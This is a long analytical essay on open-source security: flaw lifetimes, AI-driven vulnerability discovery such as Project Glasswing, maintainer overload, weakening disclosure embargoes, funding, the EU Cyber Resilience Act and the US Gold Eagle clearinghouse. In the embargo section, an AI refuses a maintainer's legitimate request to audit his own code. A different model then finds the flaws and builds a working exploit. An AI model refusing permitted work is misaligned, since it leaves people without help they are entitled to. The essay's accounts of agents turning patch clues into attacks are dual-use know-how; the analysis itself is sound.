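Heartbleed spent less than two and a half years in OpenSSL, so by the standards of that project people found it early.

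The flaws' lifetimes roughly follow an exponential curve, with half of the flaws gone after 2.8 years. On such a curve, a flaw that has survived for five years is no more likely to disappear in the next year than a new one, so a bank can't assume that old code is clean because it has been public for a long time. The curve covers only flaws that somebody eventually found, and the rest may last much longer.

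Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the lifetimes of flaws closely track the age of a project's code. Developers who keep rewriting a program remove old flaws along with the old lines, including flaws nobody has noticed. Google's money and staff may also partly explain why flaws in Chromium have short lifetimes.

Across the whole collection, the average lifetime of a flaw rose by about 43 days a year. The team thinks developers are probably adding flaws about as fast as they remove them. If they were instead introducing few new flaws and working through the old ones, the shape of the curve should have changed, and it did not. Vulnerable code is younger on average than code in general, and in Chromium the gap has widened, which may mean that the oldest parts are becoming safer.

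*Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) also found that vulnerabilities in public registry packages were persisting longer, even though the communities may be growing. Vulnerable packages on npm had an average of only 1.75 reported vulnerabilities each. Flaws spread over so many packages are hard to reduce by reviewing a few famous projects.

Ordinary bugs seem to disappear faster than security flaws. In *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, Qu (2026) examined 125,183 Linux kernel bugs of all kinds, using developers' notes on which earlier change caused each bug. The bugs lasted 2.1 years on average, with a median of 0.7. For kernel vulnerabilities, Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated an average of 4.7 years, and even those with a known origin averaged 3.6. The two collections cover different periods and use different methods, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A gap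 in this direction would be expected if people report the bugs that bother them, and it suggests that Linus's law works better for ordinary bugs than for security flaws.

Some bugs last because the conditions that trigger them rarely occur. One bug in the kernel's networking code survived from 2006 to 2025, and the developer who fixed it needed about twenty minutes of repeated stress testing to make it appear. An earlier developer had introduced it while fixing a different bug.

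Qu also reports that the share of bugs found within a year rose from 0% for those introduced in 2010 to 69% for those introduced in 2022, and calls this real progress. The true improvement is probably smaller. The 0% figure is hard to believe, and developers may have written few such notes at the time, so bugs they fixed quickly left no record. The 69% figure will fall as people find more of the bugs introduced in 2022, because the calculation leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet.

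### Whether more contributors mean fewer flaws

Several researchers have compared files within the same project and found that those more people had worked on tended to be less safe. Laurie Williams (2020), a software-security researcher, reports that files changed by six or more developers were four times as likely to contain a vulnerability as other files. Meneely and Williams (2010) extended an earlier study of the Linux kernel to PHP and Wireshark, a program for analysing network traffic. In all three projects, vulnerable files had more developers than other files.

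Those developers had changed the files, and changing code is riskier than reading it. But *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities* covers reviewers, the people Raymond's argument is about. It analyses 159,254 code reviews in Chromium and 667 vulnerabilities found after release. Files that more people had reviewed were more likely to be vulnerable, even after the researchers allowed for file size.

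This does not prove that extra reviewers cause flaws. Important and complicated files attract more developers, reviewers and bug hunters, and would probably contain more known flaws anyway. The researchers could adjust for a file's size, but adjusting for the difficulty of its code is much harder.

The Chromium study also found that files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had taken part in earlier reviews that fixed vulnerabilities. This fits the Cyber Safety Review Board's conclusion that someone with security experience could have caught the Log4j flaw in 2013. A bank choosing between two components would probably learn more by asking whether someone with security experience has reviewed each one than by counting contributors.

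### Comparing open and closed products

Researchers can measure how long flaws last in open-source code such as Linux because its full history is public. They can't do this for Windows, so there are no comparable figures. Most comparisons use counts of reported vulnerabilities, which can be badly misleading.

Anderson tried such a comparison in the early 2000s, when Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users. If all users tested equally well, Windows should have had 10 to 20 times as much testing time and a failure rate that much lower. Since Windows was clearly not that much more reliable, he inferred that Linux compensated through better code or more useful bug reports. The inference is fragile because it treats reported vulnerabilities as a measure of reliability. He also noted that Windows attracted more hostile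 attention, partly because one working attack could reach more machines.

Rescorla examined whether reports of flaws in a given version of an operating system declined as people found more of them. He found no convincing decline for two closed systems, Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, or for the open-source FreeBSD 4.0. Reports did fall for Red Hat Linux 6.2, which is also open-source, but other factors could explain that, so neither kind of system showed a clear advantage.

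Counts of reported flaws can be misleading because they depend on how hard people look. Suppose two programs each contain 100 flaws. Researchers study the first closely and report 40, but hardly anyone examines the second, and only 5 are reported. The second program looks eight times safer, but once the reported flaws are fixed, it has 95 left and the first has 60.

Reporting habits also distort the counts. Alexopoulos and colleagues note that silent fixes are more common in closed software. Reporting also varies among open-source projects, and a change in reporting is why the Linux kernel's total jumped in 2024. A single CVE number can cover several mistakes. CVE-2019-10207, for example, covers errors in several manufacturers' Bluetooth drivers that developers introduced in five separate changes over eight years.

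CISA's catalogue avoids part of this problem because it lists only flaws that attackers have used. But a product's share of the catalogue depends on how many organisations use it and how attractive those organisations are as targets. If closed products made up 80% of the entries and 80% of the systems worth attacking, their share of entries would not be evidence for or against secrecy.

The catalogue also lists vendors and products but not licences, and the products are hard to sort into open and closed because, as Black Duck's audits showed, almost every product contains some open-source code. VMware Horizon, for example, is a closed product, but Log4Shell affected it because it included the open-source Log4j. Log4Shell has a single entry in the catalogue, though it affected thousands of products, many of them closed.

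Anderson suggested a fairer test that would follow a program whose code has split into an open version and a closed one. Both would start with the same flaws, so researchers could learn more about the effect of openness from later differences. They would still need the closed version's owner to disclose every flaw it had fixed without announcing it.

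## What happens when AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them

In Anderson's model, a program's safety depends on how many hours people spend looking for its flaws. AI systems have made those hours far cheaper. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. People still do most of the checking and repairing of suspected flaws, and in open-source projects many of them are volunteers.

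### How an AI system finds a flaw

Older scanning tools mostly search code for known patterns, such as a call to a function that programmers often misuse. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* describes a model that instead reads the source code, works out how its parts interact and follows data through them. With Log4j, that would have meant following a visitor's name from the login box to the logging library and noticing that the library could treat part of the name as an instruction.

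Anthropic has published a fairly detailed account of how it handles flaws in open-source projects:

1. A control program maps the code and starts several copies of the model to search it.
2. The model proposes flaws and tries to trigger them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts every distinct crash or suspected flaw as a candidate.
3. A specialist, usually at one of six outside security firms, tries to reproduce the flaw and rates its severity again.
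4. If the flaw is real, the specialist checks whether a fix already exists and writes a private report to the maintainers.
5. The maintainers decide whether the flaw matters, write a patch, test it and release it.

Computers can do the first two steps on hundreds of projects at once. The third takes judgement because many crashes are harmless. For example, the faulty code may run only when someone who already controls the machine triggers it. The last step is slow because a patch has to remove the flaw without breaking the programs that depend on the component.

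### Project Glasswing in May 2026

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered too dangerous to release to the public, so that they could find flaws in their own software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the results as of 22 May, and they shrink at almost every stage:

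| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates of every severity | 23,019 |
| Candidates that the model rated serious (high or critical) | 6,202 |
| Of these, candidates that people had reviewed | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Serious flaws patched | 75 |

Some maintainers had asked for findings without a human check, and 175 of the 530 reported flaws had been rated serious only by the model. The 530 are therefore not all among the 1,094 confirmed flaws.

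About 91% of the reviewed candidates were real and 62% were serious. If the same share of the unreviewed ones were serious, the 6,202 would contain nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Specialists confirmed one such flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. The flaw would have let an attacker forge a certificate and put up a fake bank website that looked genuine to the visitor's device.

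Anthropic offered three explanations for the small number of patches. Most reports were recent, and its policy gives maintainers 90 days. Some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without saying so. Many were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

Organisations with paid staff repaired their own code much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model. Companies using Claude Security, Anthropic's commercial scanner, patched over 2,100 in the scanner's first three weeks. Firefox is open source and Mozilla's employees still fixed it quickly, so publishing the code cannot be what slows repairs.

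### VulnCheck's count in November

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has audited Glasswing since April. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) cites Anthropic's count of 37,966 candidate flaws as of 2 November. Anthropic's ledger, a public list of the findings it has reported or plans to report, marked only 217 as fixed. Garrity traced 442 CVE numbers to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026, and knew of two that attackers had exploited.

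According to VulnCheck, Anthropic added 11,813 findings in the two months from September to November, while the ledger gained 15 fixes. That is about 788 new findings for every new fix.

However, the ledger undercounts fixes. Anthropic's (2026) dashboard, which gives totals without details, showed 629 patched flaws on the same day. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported that the dashboard showed 421. So maintainers patched about 208 more flaws between the two counts, and the ratio falls to about 57 findings per fix.

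The ledger probably lags because of its secrecy rules. It hides a flaw's project and details until the disclosure window closes, usually around 45 days after a patch. A flaw that maintainers patched in October could still look unfixed in early November. Garrity suspected careless record-keeping instead, and Anthropic does update the ledger only in occasional batches. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that neither the ledger nor the dashboard covers flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

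The 57-to-1 ratio is a poor measure of how maintainers are coping, because nobody has checked most of the candidates and maintainers can fix only the flaws that reach them. The number of flaws reported to them is a better starting point. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities and knew of 97 patches, according to dashboard text that Coopersmith (2026) shared with a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 patches. Between those dates, maintainers patched roughly one flaw for every six or seven new reports.

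The backlog is still growing, and so is the number of candidates that Anthropic has not reported. That number rose from about 21,400 in May to about 32,900 in November, even though Anthropic had more than tripled the number of reports. Some candidates will be false alarms or duplicates, but the rest are flaws that an attacker with a similar model could find first.

VulnCheck also misread the jump in the ledger's duplicates from 2 to more than 1,600. Anthropic defines a duplicate in its glossary as a finding that matches another of its own findings, and it puts flaws that outsiders already knew about in a different category. Garrity instead took the increase as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic withheld them.

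The fact that only two flaws were exploited is weak evidence that the danger was exaggerated. The project aims to have flaws patched before attackers learn of them, and a flaw patched that early may never appear on a list of exploited flaws. The small number would be stronger evidence if attackers had ignored flaws that stayed unpatched long after publication.

Garrity's point about severity is stronger. The outside firms gave the same rating as Claude in 88% of 1,868 cases, but they agreed with only 170 of its 302 "critical" ratings. Maintainers were even more sceptical. Of the findings that both they and Claude had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers know how people use their software, but they may also have reasons to play down its flaws.

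VulnCheck sells data that helps companies decide which vulnerabilities to fix first, and an earlier audit, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, ends with an invitation to try VulnCheck's products. Anthropic sells the scanner whose abilities Glasswing advertises. Anthropic had not answered a request for comment when *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported VulnCheck's criticism on 11 November.

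### What the reports cost maintainers

Popular open-source projects used to receive two or three bug reports a week, and less popular ones about one a month. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that by March 2026 some were receiving hundreds at a time. Anyone can now set up an AI agent to search projects and submit reports, and many senders could not answer maintainers' questions about their reports.

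A maintainer of the image-processing program ImageMagick said it used to take 30 minutes to an hour to read and understand one security report. At that rate, 200 reports would take 100 to 200 hours, or up to five working weeks, not counting the time needed to fix the flaws.

The developers of curl, a widely used file-transfer tool, tried to reduce the flow of reports by ending cash rewards for them. They also stopped taking reports through HackerOne, a service that manages reward programmes, but returned to it a month later because GitHub and email worked less well (Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026)). They did not bring back the rewards.

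The reports then improved. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, said that the flood of poor reports had tapered off since March as models got better, according to CyberScoop. Better reports can take more of a maintainer's time, though, because maintainers can dismiss nonsense quickly but have to investigate plausible claims. A contributor to the security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) wrote in July that the bugs were now real but that most were of no practical use to an attacker; the people with the skill to tell which ones were useful were already busy.

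Stenberg's experience with Anthropic's reports was similar. In the spring, Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities in curl, of which one was real, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms. By early November he had received 45 more reports. VulnCheck could check the status of 34. The curl team had judged 25 of those and found that 6, or 24%, described vulnerabilities, all of them minor.

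Anthropic reports on its dashboard that 94.2% of reviewed findings were real. The two figures differ partly because the firms count a real bug as valid even if the maintainers would never fix it, for instance because normal use doesn't reach the faulty code. Curl is also an unusually hard test, since its developers have rewritten or changed each line at least four times on average and had already used AI tools to find bugs. But neither explanation reduces the work for a maintainer who has to read 34 reports to find a handful of minor flaws.

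Maintainers are also taking on more of the checking. Of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported by November, it sent 3,225 to maintainers without an outside firm's review. In October it launched a service that sends unreviewed findings to projects that apply and that Anthropic judges to be established and critical to security. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends the service only for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

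Groups searching the same code can waste each other's time by reporting the same flaws. The security company AISLE found a vulnerability in the OpenSSL library and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported the same flaw. This will happen more often as more people use similar models to search the same popular projects, and under private reporting none of them can see what the others have sent.

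The Linux kernel's developers responded to AI bug reports by moving them to a public channel, where people can see what others have already reported, according to the blog post *AI Bug Reports Are Drowning Open Source*. The post also recommends that projects demand a reproducer, a small program or input that makes the flaw appear, because writing a vague report takes almost no effort. Attackers can read a public channel too, so it suits minor bugs better than flaws that would let someone take over a server.

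Published vulnerabilities are also rising overall. The CVE programme had issued 88,601 numbers by 29 October 2026, up 125.3% on the same date a year earlier, according to Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*. That total includes closed software, and changes in reporting habits can inflate it.

### GitHub and Microsoft's pilot of checked reports

GitHub and its owner Microsoft tried doing more of the work before reporting flaws. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes how their pilot, Codename MDASH, reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six projects. A Microsoft model scanned the code, and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each flaw by hand and proposed a repair, spending about two days on each project.

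By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws (56%) and released 14 of the fixes, according to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026). The equivalent fix rate for Glasswing was 12%. The comparison favors the pilot, because all six of its projects already received money from a GitHub security fund and had agreed to take part, while Glasswing's reports went to 680 projects, some well maintained and others not.

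Still, the result supports what a maintainer of Netty, one of the six projects, said about the pilot, which is that finding flaws is no longer the bottleneck and repairs depend on the maintainers' limited time. A report that includes a tested explanation and a suggested patch takes less of that time. But the method is hard to expand. At two working days per project, one such team would need about eight years to cover 1,000 projects. Industry coalitions have formed to share this kind of work.

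The other 41 flaws had no released fix by mid-November, so users faced a backport gap for any that had already been fixed in public code.

### Why embargoes protect less than they used to

The period of secrecy in coordinated disclosure, called an embargo, usually lasts up to 90 days. It works only if outsiders cannot guess the flaw from clues such as a question on a mailing list or an odd change in the public code.

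In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (2026), Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents have made such guesses easy. He helps maintain cohttp, a web component for the programming language OCaml. In August 2026 he received a private report of a path traversal flaw that someone had found with an Anthropic model. This kind of flaw lets a visitor read files on the machine outside the folder a website is meant to serve.

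Before examining the patch in detail, he asked his own AI tools to look for that general kind of problem. Claude refused on security grounds, but the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro found several related flaws. His agent then built a working attack on a test server in under a minute. He had told it roughly where to look and what kind of mistake to expect, about as much as someone might reveal in a careless remark.

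He then publicly posted a proposed fix for other developers to review. Within about ten minutes, his website was receiving requests that tried the same trick. He concluded that automated systems were watching public repositories for security fixes. Attackers constantly try path traversal on all kinds of websites, so despite the suggestive timing, requests to one server are weak evidence that somebody had read his fix. His own experiment is better evidence because it shows what a watcher could have done.

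In an older experiment that he cites, Fang and colleagues gave an agent built on GPT-4 a set of 15 known vulnerabilities. The agent exploited 87% of them when it had the public description of each flaw, but only 7% without it. GPT-4 is far behind current models, so both figures would probably be higher today.

Madhavapeddy also points out that the average time between a patch and the first attack has fallen from about 63 days in 2018–19 to minus 7 days, so attacks now start a week before the patch on average. This figure doesn't show that leaks from embargoes caused the drop, because it includes flaws that attackers discovered themselves. A few flaws that they had used for months before a patch could pull the average below zero.

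People could work out flaws from public fixes before AI tools existed, as someone may have done with Log4j. AI has reduced the effort enough that someone could try this on every suspicious change in thousands of small projects. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, cites Simon Willison's view that open-source projects will need new ways of handling such flaws.

One response is to shorten the time that flaws are kept secret. Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws from January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). This would give attackers less time to rediscover a flaw, but it would also put more pressure on the maintainers who have asked Anthropic to slow down. Google can send small security updates directly to Chrome users, but Madhavapeddy can't do that for cohttp because other people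 build it into their own products and he doesn't control when they update.

### NHS England and the closing of public code

If AI can search public code for flaws and watch it for fixes, an organisation may want to take its code offline. In spring 2026 NHS England, which runs the public health service in England, ordered its code repositories to be made private. The Government Digital Service, which advises British public bodies on technology, recommended that they keep their code open by default.

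Whether closing a repository reduces risk depends first on who already has a copy, and the owner usually can't find that out. Closing an obscure repository hides the code if nobody has copied it. The owner of a well-known repository has to assume that attackers can get an old version.

An old version stays useful to attackers for a long time. In the 11 open-source projects that Alexopoulos and colleagues studied, half of the flaws were gone after 2.8 years. If flaws in a health service's code disappeared at the same rate, about 78% of those present on the day it closed its repository would still be there a year later (0.5^(1/2.8)), and an attacker could find them in the old copy. A model can search that copy as easily as it could search the public repository.

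Closing the repository also does not hide the open-source components in the finished software, which attackers can study in the original projects. If a programmer left a password in the public code, the organisation has to change it, because making the repository private does not remove the password from other people's copies.

Making a repository private hides later changes from attackers, including new code and security fixes. This benefit grows as the attackers' old copy goes out of date. However, outside researchers also lose sight of the changes, and other public bodies that reuse the code no longer receive its fixes. These losses are close to zero for a repository that no outsider ever examined or reused.

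An organisation that runs its own code can get much of this benefit without closing all its source code. Unlike Log4j's maintainers, a health service that is the only user of a booking system can write a security fix in private, install it on its own servers and then publish it. No server still has the flaw by the time an AI agent can read the fix.

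## Who pays for open-source security and who is legally responsible

A health service that writes its own booking system pays for the system's security and gets the benefit. With a shared component, the maintainer does the work and thousands of other organisations get most of the benefit. Suppose 1,000 companies use a component, and a thorough review costing $50,000 would save each of them $1,000 in expected losses. The review would save $1 million in total, but a company that paid for it alone would lose $49,000. Each company does best by waiting for somebody else to pay, so the review may never happen.

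The threat of a lawsuit gives most suppliers a reason to spend money on safety. Open-source licences remove much of that pressure. Fast-glob's MIT licence, for example, offers the software "as is" and rules out claims against its authors. Few volunteers would publish code without such a clause, because they could not afford even a small share of the cost of a major breach. Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million after a breach that began with a flaw in a free component.

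### Measuring the gap between cost and benefit

Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou of Harvard Business School estimated both sides in *The Value of Open Source Software*. They could not multiply price by sales, because most open-source programs are free and nobody can fully count their users, as heise online's *Harvard study* explains. Instead they estimated what it would cost to write the programs again. Their data came from a census of open-source code inside companies' products and from records of the code in companies' websites, according to The Decoder.

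Writing every widely used open-source package once would cost $4.15 billion, but the cost would be $8.8 trillion if every company had to write its own version of each package it uses. A package that costs $100,000 to write and has 5,000 corporate users adds $100,000 to the first figure and $500 million to the second. Dividing the second total by the first gives about 2,100, which is roughly the average number of companies using each package, weighted by the package's cost. The economists conclude, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), that firms would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source didn't exist.

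The $8.8 trillion estimate overstates what companies would really pay, because without open source many would buy a commercial product, share the work with others or go without. It also measures the value of having the code, not of having it secure, and the $4.15 billion cost of writing the code leaves out yearly maintenance. But these objections hardly matter, because even a hundredth of the estimated benefit would be more than 20 times that cost.

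About 95% of the value comes from the work of some 3,000 developers. Paying each of them $100,000 a year would cost $300 million, or less than a hundredth of one percent of the $3.4 trillion that the world spent on software in 2020. (Many of them already have employers who pay for this work, so the real shortfall is smaller.)

### What the funding schemes have bought

Money for open-source security has often followed a disaster. Weeks after Heartbleed in 2014, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative. About a dozen technology companies each pledged $100,000 a year for three years. The programme paid for two full-time developers at OpenSSL and an audit of its code. This helped a project that was by then widely known to be critical, but the Log4j flaw was also in public code when the programme began and remained there for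 more than seven years afterwards.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), also part of the Linux Foundation, later took over this work. Its Alpha-Omega project started in 2022 with $5 million from Microsoft and Google. Alpha-Omega pays for security specialists at important projects, such as the Python Software Foundation, and for automated searches of many smaller ones.

In 2022, Germany's economics ministry launched the Sovereign Tech Fund, which uses public money to commission specific maintenance work from open-source projects that companies and public bodies depend on, including Log4j and curl. A government has a better reason to pay than any single company because it can count the benefit to all its taxpayers, though foreign users benefit too.

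The threat of AI-discovered flaws brought in more money in 2026. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April, it gave $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, according to *Introducing Project Glasswing* (Zemlin, 2026). It also promised up to $100 million in credits for using its models, 25 times the cash. The credits can pay for finding flaws and drafting patches, but not for maintainers' time. Zemlin, who runs the Linux Foundation, is more hopeful. He reports that Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, was sceptical at first but now considers some AI-written patches "pretty good".

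By summer maintainers had more reports than they could handle, and companies formed coalitions to help with repairs. Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, lists five:

| Initiative | Launched in 2026 | Led by |
|---|---|---|
| Lightwell | May | IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat |
| Athena | June | Chainguard, a software security company |
| Akrites | June | The Linux Foundation |
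| Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance | June | FINOS, the Linux Foundation's forum for the financial sector |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | July | NVIDIA |

Banks helped create the demand. Chainguard's security chief told Poireault that banks with access to the best AI models were finding vulnerabilities they weren't equipped to fix. Lightwell has by far the largest sum attached, $5 billion, but Red Hat says Lightwell's mission is to meet the needs of its own enterprise customers. A repaired package that goes only to those customers doesn't help a small charity running the same code. All five coalitions should be judged by how many of their repairs reach the original projects, but they are too new to judge yet.

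### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) puts the main legal duties on whoever sells a product, even if volunteers wrote most of its code. It covers software and hardware that can connect to a device or network and are supplied commercially in the EU. A free product can still count as commercial, for instance if the supplier uses it to sell other services.

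The duties depend on a person's or organisation's role:

| Role | Example | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | A company that sells a booking system to hospitals | Secure design, checks on components, security updates, reporting | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Open-source software steward | A foundation that supports a component used in commercial products | A security policy, cooperation with authorities, limited reporting | None |
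| Unpaid maintainer | A volunteer who publishes a component and earns nothing from it | None | None |
| Contributor | A programmer who sends a fix to someone else's project | None | None |

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act defines a manufacturer as any person or organisation that develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. According to Fermigier (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, a review of the law for French open-source developers, this includes a contractor who writes a program for a single customer, but not one who only installs or configures existing software. A company that substantially modifies someone else's product and then supplies it takes on a manufacturer's duties for the part it changed, or for the whole product if the change affects the product's overall security. Companies that sell their own forks should therefore expect to be legally responsible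 for them.

From December 2027, a manufacturer must:

- check the components it builds in, including free ones. It might look at a component's history of security updates, search vulnerability databases or run its own tests;
- draw up a software bill of materials (SBOM) that covers at least the top-level dependencies;
- release the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities;
- fix flaws, including those in components, for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter;
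- tell a component's maintainer about any flaw it finds there, and share the repair if it has written one.

The SBOM rule is weak. Log4j was usually an indirect dependency, so a list of top-level dependencies could have left it out. Manufacturers also don't have to give the list to their customers, although authorities can demand it. The duty to share fixes is more promising, because a company can now fix its own copy and leave other users exposed.

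A **steward** is an organisation, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use and keeps it viable. The Apache Software Foundation seems to fit this description. Stewards must write down a security policy and cooperate with the authorities. They must also report serious attacks on the systems they provide to developers and, to the extent that they take part in development, flaws that attackers are using. Only legal persons, such as foundations, associations and companies, can be stewards, so an individual such as fast-glob's maintainer cannot.

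Fermigier points out that the English and French texts conflict over who can be a steward. The English text says an organisation "other than a manufacturer", which seems to bar any company that manufactures anything. The French text means "other than the manufacturer" of the software in question. All 24 language versions have equal force. The European Commission's guidance of July 2026 is more permissive than either text, since it lets one company be the manufacturer of its paid edition and the steward of its free edition. But the guidance is not binding, and the Commission could change it.

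**Exemptions.** Non-profit organisations are exempt from the manufacturer rules if they spend all their surplus on non-profit aims. A package registry does not become a distributor merely by hosting files. Software that a public body develops only for its own use is exempt, as are products made exclusively for defence. The law also does not cover ordinary websites, so it would not have required Equifax to patch its consumer portal.

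**Reporting.** Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents, and any vulnerability in their product that attackers are already using, to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. If the maker of the hospital booking system learns of such a vulnerability at 9 a.m. on a Monday, it must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a fuller notice by 9 a.m. on Thursday. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available or, for an incident, within a month of the fuller notice. The company must also tell affected users. Small companies must meet the 24-hour deadline for the early warning too, but face no fine for missing it.

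These duties also apply to products already on the market. If the flaw is in a shared component, many manufacturers may each have to report it, though Fermigier notes that a manufacturer does not have to if its product can never run the faulty code. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that companies cannot yet connect their own systems to the reporting platform, so staff have to fill in each form by hand.

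The European rule is less likely than China's to give a state early knowledge of unused flaws, because it covers only vulnerabilities that some attacker already has. Still, the platform will be an attractive target because it will hold details of unpatched flaws. The national team that receives a report may delay passing it on for security reasons.

The remaining dates are:

- **9 December 2026:** EU countries must apply a separate directive on defective products. It makes manufacturers liable for damage without proof of fault, and a failure to provide security updates could trigger that liability.
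- **11 December 2027:** the rest of the Cyber Resilience Act takes effect, including the duties of stewards. Products sold before this date escape everything except the reporting rules, unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them later.
- **11 September 2028:** the Commission must report on how well the reporting platform works.
- **11 December 2030:** the Commission's first full review of the law is due.

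Fermigier found that, as of September 2026, the EU had not published any of the harmonised standards that would give manufacturers a standard way to show compliance. It also had not set up the voluntary scheme under which a developer, a user or a public body could have an open-source component assessed once for everyone.

### From supplier attestations to Gold Eagle in the United States

The US government has relied on its power as a customer. After the SolarWinds attack, President Biden's Executive Order 14028 of May 2021 told federal agencies to demand better security from their software suppliers. Under M-22-18, a 2022 memorandum from the White House budget office, suppliers had to sign a form attesting that they followed secure development practices, and agencies could also ask them for an SBOM.

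As in Europe, the duty fell on the seller. A company that sold the Pentagon a product containing fast-glob would have signed an attestation for the whole product, and nobody would have asked fast-glob's maintainer for one. Agencies did not need an attestation for open-source software they downloaded for free, so nobody vouched for that code.

The budget office withdrew these rules in January 2026 with memorandum M-26-05, arguing that they had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Each agency now decides what assurance it needs based on its own risks. Agencies may still ask for the attestation or an SBOM, but suppliers can no longer expect every agency to ask for the same thing.

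On 14 July 2026 the White House (2026) then announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse to coordinate repairs of software vulnerabilities, which President Trump had ordered on 2 June. The law firm Steptoe lists Gold Eagle's members as the Treasury, defence and homeland security secretaries, the National Cyber Director, and the heads of the National Security Agency and CISA. They are supposed to stop organisations from scanning the same software twice, confirm which reported flaws are real, and decide which fixes should go out first.

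K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains that participation is voluntary for companies. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that the clearinghouse does not order anyone to fix a flaw. At the launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Protection matters because a central list of unpatched flaws would be valuable to any spy, and one of the members is an intelligence agency.

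In August, CISA and the Treasury launched a Gold Eagle tool that helps validate vulnerability reports and identifies duplicates (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). The White House had promised to receive and patch vulnerabilities at unprecedented speed and scale. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said such promises were overblown, but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. The tool can reduce the number of reports maintainers have to review, but someone still has to write and test the fixes.

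### Who should carry the duty

The best argument for putting duties on commercial users is that they have both the money and the information. The maker of a hospital booking system knows which components the system uses and what would happen if one failed, while a component's maintainer usually doesn't know that the hospital relies on it. The maker can also choose a different component, pay for a review or charge a little more for its product.

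Critics reply that companies will pass the work on to volunteers. In January 2022 a large company emailed curl's Daniel Stenberg a list of questions about Log4j and asked for answers within 24 hours. Curl does not use Log4j, and the company had no contract with him. He offered to answer if it bought support. OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026) stresses that the manufacturer remains responsible when it traces an exploited flaw to an open-source component, but expects manufacturers to approach projects for information and help. If 500 manufacturers contacted a project on the same day, even one-sentence replies could take a maintainer all morning.

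A legal duty on maintainers would put repairs where they take the least work, because one fix in the original project can protect every product built from it, while 1,000 manufacturers working separately may write 1,000 patches. But a duty doesn't give volunteers more time, and they can quit. At XZ Utils, a threat of fines would have given the maintainer even more reason to accept Jia Tan's offer of help. The first draft of the Cyber Resilience Act in 2022 alarmed open-source developers because it left unclear when their work counted as commercial. Lawmakers then exempted unpaid maintainers and created the role of steward, which carries lighter duties.

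The exemption protects unpaid work better than it protects the small businesses that might replace it. Under the Act, charging for technical support can count as commercial activity if the price does more than cover costs, so a volunteer who starts to earn a living from a component may become its manufacturer, with a manufacturer's duties. Accepting donations does not count as commercial activity as long as the maintainer does not intend to make a profit.

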